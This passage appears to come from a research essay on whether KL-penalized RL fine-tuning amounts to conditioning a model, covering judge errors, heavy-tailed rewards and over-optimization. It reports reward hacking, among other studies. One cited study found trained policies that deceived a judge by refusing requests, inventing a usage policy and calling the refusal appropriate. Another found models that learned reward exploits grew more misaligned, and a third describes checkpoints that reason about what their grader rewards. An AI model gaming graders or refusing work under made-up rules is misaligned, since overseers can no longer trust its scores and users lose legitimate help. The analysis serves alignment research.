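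The critics accept that variety can help when a developer samples several times, but they think the reward should encourage it. Suppose one method solves 60% of problems and another solves the remaining 40%. A model that always uses the first method solves 60%, however many attempts it gets. If it chooses between the methods with equal probability each time, it solves 75% on average within two attempts. But a model that is told its first attempt failed can switch methods and solve every problem, without any randomness. A developer could train it to do this by rewarding it for solving a problem after earlier attempts have failed. Keeping the model close to web text is at best an indirect way to get the same result. In the critics' view, the KL penalty is useful mainly for exploration and for slowing the policy's changes enough that the reward model stays accurate.

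Defenders of conditioning reply that good feedback may never be available for some tasks, such as telling the truth about matters that raters can't check. If the fine-tuned model remains a conditional of the original one, bad feedback can change it only to a limited extent. The original distribution is also valuable in itself to someone who wants a model that predicts the world well.

Others in the debate point to models that query a search engine or hold a conversation. Each output of such a model is an action with consequences, so a developer may well want the best action in each situation. The gamble in the section on control supports their view, since naive conditioning on success led to the worse action when chance affected the outcome. The case for preserving a distribution is stronger for a system meant only to represent human knowledge.

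The critics are right when the reward is correct, because randomness loses reward without any benefit that the reward couldn't have included. When the reward is wrong, both sides want the policy to stay close to the original model. The remaining question is whether being a conditional of that model gives the policy any more protection than closeness alone.

### A rare mistake by the judge

Suppose 99.9% of the reference model's answers are good and the other 0.1% are bad, but the judge that supplies the reward gives the bad ones a score 1 point higher. These are the shares of bad answers under different policies:

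| Policy | Bad answers |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.3% |
| Tilted, β = 0.2 | 13% |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 96% |
| Conditioned on the judge's highest score | 100% |
| Conditioned on at least the score of a good answer | 0.1% |

Conditioning can be the worst policy in the table or one of the safest, depending on the score requested. The tilted distribution is also an exact posterior at every β, yet almost all its answers are bad at β = 0.1.

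*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this type of error. Checking samples from the reference model is unlikely to reveal it, because the judge is right about 999 answers in 1,000. Suppose the bad answers come in 100 equally likely varieties, and expert labels correct the judge only on the exact answers the experts see. By the paper's theorem, even after experts label 71,000 samples from the reference model, there is a 95% probability that at least 73% of the optimum's answers at β = 0.1 would be bad.

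Their remedy, envelope sampling, selects answers to label from a distribution that covers what the optimized model might plausibly produce. With suitable settings, about 1,500 labels would be enough in this example. A real judge would generalize from its corrections, so the gap should be smaller in practice. But in their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with envelope samples also reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted), while using samples from the reference model did not.

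### Errors with heavy tails

The judge's error in that example had a fixed upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors with no upper limit. The paper defines the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if Pr(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases, so that exp(ax) × Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every a > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected measured reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.

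To construct such a policy, pick a high threshold t. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, keep their relative proportions, and scale down everything else to compensate. Since each of these outputs scores more than t, they add at least c to the expected reward. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × log(c / (t × Pr(U > t)))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. This would not happen with an exponential tail, because the logarithm would grow in proportion to t.

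For example, let Pr(U > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1, which gives an average reward of 1.5. With c = 10:

| Threshold t | Reference chance of exceeding t | New chance | Expected measured reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

If c also grows slowly with t, for instance as t^0.2, the measured reward grows without limit while the divergence still goes to zero.

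The measured reward can rise without the outputs getting better. If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference model goes to zero can't have an average V noticeably above that model's, so the measured gain is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

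Heavy tails also undermine the equivalence between conditioning and maximizing. The tilted distribution needs a finite normalizing constant Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the reference model. With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist and the penalized objective has no maximum. The result of training then depends on its dynamics, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not end at one of the policies they construct. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, because the policy can then keep raising its score by making rare errors more extreme.

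Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. If the measured reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with KL divergence d can raise its average by at most σ√(2d). Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Tilting at β = 1 raises the average measured reward by 5, of which 1 is an increase in V. Kwa and colleagues prove that when V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit as β goes to zero.

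### Conditioning on a high score

Kwa and colleagues also analyse a policy that simply conditions on the measured reward exceeding a threshold. Let V be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the error have the same heavy tail as before, so Pr(X > x) = 1/x³:

| Threshold | Reference outputs that pass | Average true value of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.29 |
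| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 |

The lowest threshold removes nearly all the bad outputs. At the highest threshold, the outputs that pass are hardly better than average, because a score of 100 requires an enormous error, and good outputs are barely more likely than bad ones to get that score.

Their general theorem shows that conditioning on ever higher scores returns the average true value, V, to where it started. It assumes that V and the error, X, are independent and that X has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, much heavier than V's. If X's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit, as it did under the KL penalty.

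Extreme conditioning therefore does no better than extreme maximizing. In one respect it is worse than the policy they construct, which gains nothing but stays close to the reference model, whereas conditioning on a score of 100 gains almost nothing and moves the policy by a KL divergence of 13.8. But conditioning on a threshold always defines a distribution, even where the tilted distribution does not exist, and a moderate threshold works well in this example.

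### How reward models err

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama-7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal in two of these three tests, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

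Random sampling reveals little about extreme values, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama was so unlikely to produce this sequence that using it 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the space, but it found nothing like the construction's enormous rewards at low KL divergence.

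Yet reward models with light-tailed scores still lead to over-optimization, in which true quality falls as the measured reward rises. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, which breaks the independence assumption. In their example, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre outputs can have large errors, so they dominate the highest scores. (Kwa and colleagues say that the average V then returns to 0. It actually approaches 1, because the better of the mediocre outputs reach a high score more easily, but it does stop improving.)

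*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) classifies what happens to best-of-n as n grows, when true quality is bounded and each draw has an independent error. With normal errors, quality approaches the best possible. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls back to the reference model's average. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off at the average of a tilted distribution with true quality as the reward and the scale of the errors as β. If the rewards in the running example were true qualities and the judge's errors had a scale of 0.1, best-of-n would approach (0.003, 0.402, 0.595) as n grew. Here the exponential likelihood describes how the evidence arises and doesn't have to be stipulated.

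Even normally distributed errors can do harm if they are largest for bad answers. Best-of-n can then do worse than a random draw.

### Over-optimization in recent experiments

Gui and colleagues also examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 candidate answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were no less accurate than average. All six exceptions were in MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, best-of-n was 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than a single draw at n = 32. Failures were therefore rare, but these results don't show what would happen with more than 32 candidates.

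Training against a learned judge fails more easily. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained language models against those judges with GRPO. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, the scores they gave kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores began to fall. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty by default because they had not found that it improved performance.

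A KL penalty might have to be much stronger than usual to help. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. Suppose one answer's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's. Even at β = 0.1, a hundred times the common setting of 0.001, the tilted distribution would multiply the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by exp(10), or about 22,000.

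Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also got high scores from the stronger model, but they did so by deceiving it. They refused the request, made up a usage policy that forbade it, and then declared the refusal appropriate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw a similar pattern in clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained on a reward model alone, its score kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. The habits this training encouraged spread to most responses and to the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. Their method has a language model inspect samples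 during training and write new penalties for such habits, which allowed training to continue longer before quality fell.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo left out the KL penalty. The equivalence proof does not cover training without the penalty, so any claim that such training merely conditions the model needs other support.

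### From equal targets to equal behaviour in training

If conditioning and reward maximization share a target, the equivalence proof supports a limited conclusion about behaviour on the training prompts. If a policy's penalized reward is δ below the optimum, its reverse KL divergence from the tilted distribution is δ/β. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two is at most √(δ/(2β)).

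With a shortfall of 0.001 and β = 0.1, this distance is at most 0.07, so the trained policy must behave much like the posterior. With the same shortfall and β = 0.001, the limit is 0.71, which allows very different behaviour. Developers can't easily measure the shortfall because it depends on log Z. Equal targets therefore imply similar behaviour in training only when the optimization nearly succeeds and β is not tiny.

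### From equal targets to equal behaviour on new inputs

The training objective is an average over training prompts, so prompts outside the training set don't affect it. Two policies can therefore both be exactly optimal and still answer a new prompt in opposite ways. How the network responds to a new prompt depends on its architecture, its earlier training and the path fine-tuning took, none of which appears in the proof.

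Rejection sampling has an advantage here because it applies the reward to each new prompt and still samples from the posterior. But the reward model may be wrong about unfamiliar prompts, and then the method samples correctly from a bad posterior.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that when models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in their reward, they also became more misaligned in wider tests. The effect was smaller when the training prompt presented the exploit as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. This fits the conditioning view, since an exploit that the developer has allowed is weak evidence that the text comes from a dishonest author.

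Another result in the paper fits this account less well. The experimenters tried to implant a protective belief in the model by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but learning to exploit the reward still made it more misaligned. A predictor that really held the belief should have drawn a more innocent conclusion from the exploits. Either the belief was superficial or the model was not updating like a Bayesian predictor.

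Filtering and imitation can also make a model's flaws worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used a reward model to select answers from models with known flaws, then fine-tuned the models on those answers. This approximates conditioning without a reinforcement learning update. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance. Emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow bad habit, fell in 75% of runs. Sycophancy fell in only 10% of runs and usually grew worse.

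*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* compares the two approaches more directly, by training an image generator using GRPO with a KL penalty and comparing it with selecting the best of 16 images from the original model. Among the images that people labelled correct, judges based on object detectors passed a much smaller share of the selected images than of the trained model's images. The two approaches therefore produced different kinds of correct image, and an automatic score would have exaggerated the benefit of training.

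These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training method, because the models had different targets. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model on samples accepted by rejection sampling and train another copy with reinforcement learning at the same β. If both came equally close to the tilted distribution on the training prompts, any difference on unfamiliar prompts would come from the training method.

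### From equal targets to equal goals

Two models that behave identically on every input may still have different internal goals, because different computations can produce the same probability distribution over outputs. Suppose developers train a model to satisfy probes that detect signs of truthfulness in its internal activations, then train a second model to copy the first one's outputs. The two models give the same answers, but only the first has learned to make its activations satisfy the probes.

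The proof doesn't support the opposite fear either. The inversion behind DPO shows that any policy that gives positive probability to the same texts as the reference model is optimal for some reward. Being optimal for a reward is therefore not evidence that a network represents or wants that reward. Whether training has produced a predictor or an agent depends on the network's internals, so showing that conditioning and maximizing have the same target doesn't settle it.

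*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents a later hypothesis related to the conditioning hypothesis. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. It cites evidence from models' behaviour, generalization and internals. A forum version of the paper lists as open questions how this will change as reinforcement learning grows and how to detect agency that does not belong to the persona.

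OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader rewards. It calls models "reward-seeking" if they act on their beliefs about this, whether they value approval for its own sake or use it to protect another objective. We would expect this reasoning from an agent that maximizes reward, but also from a predictor that had learned to continue the text of an AI trying to score well. Such a predictor could exploit a flawed grader just as effectively.
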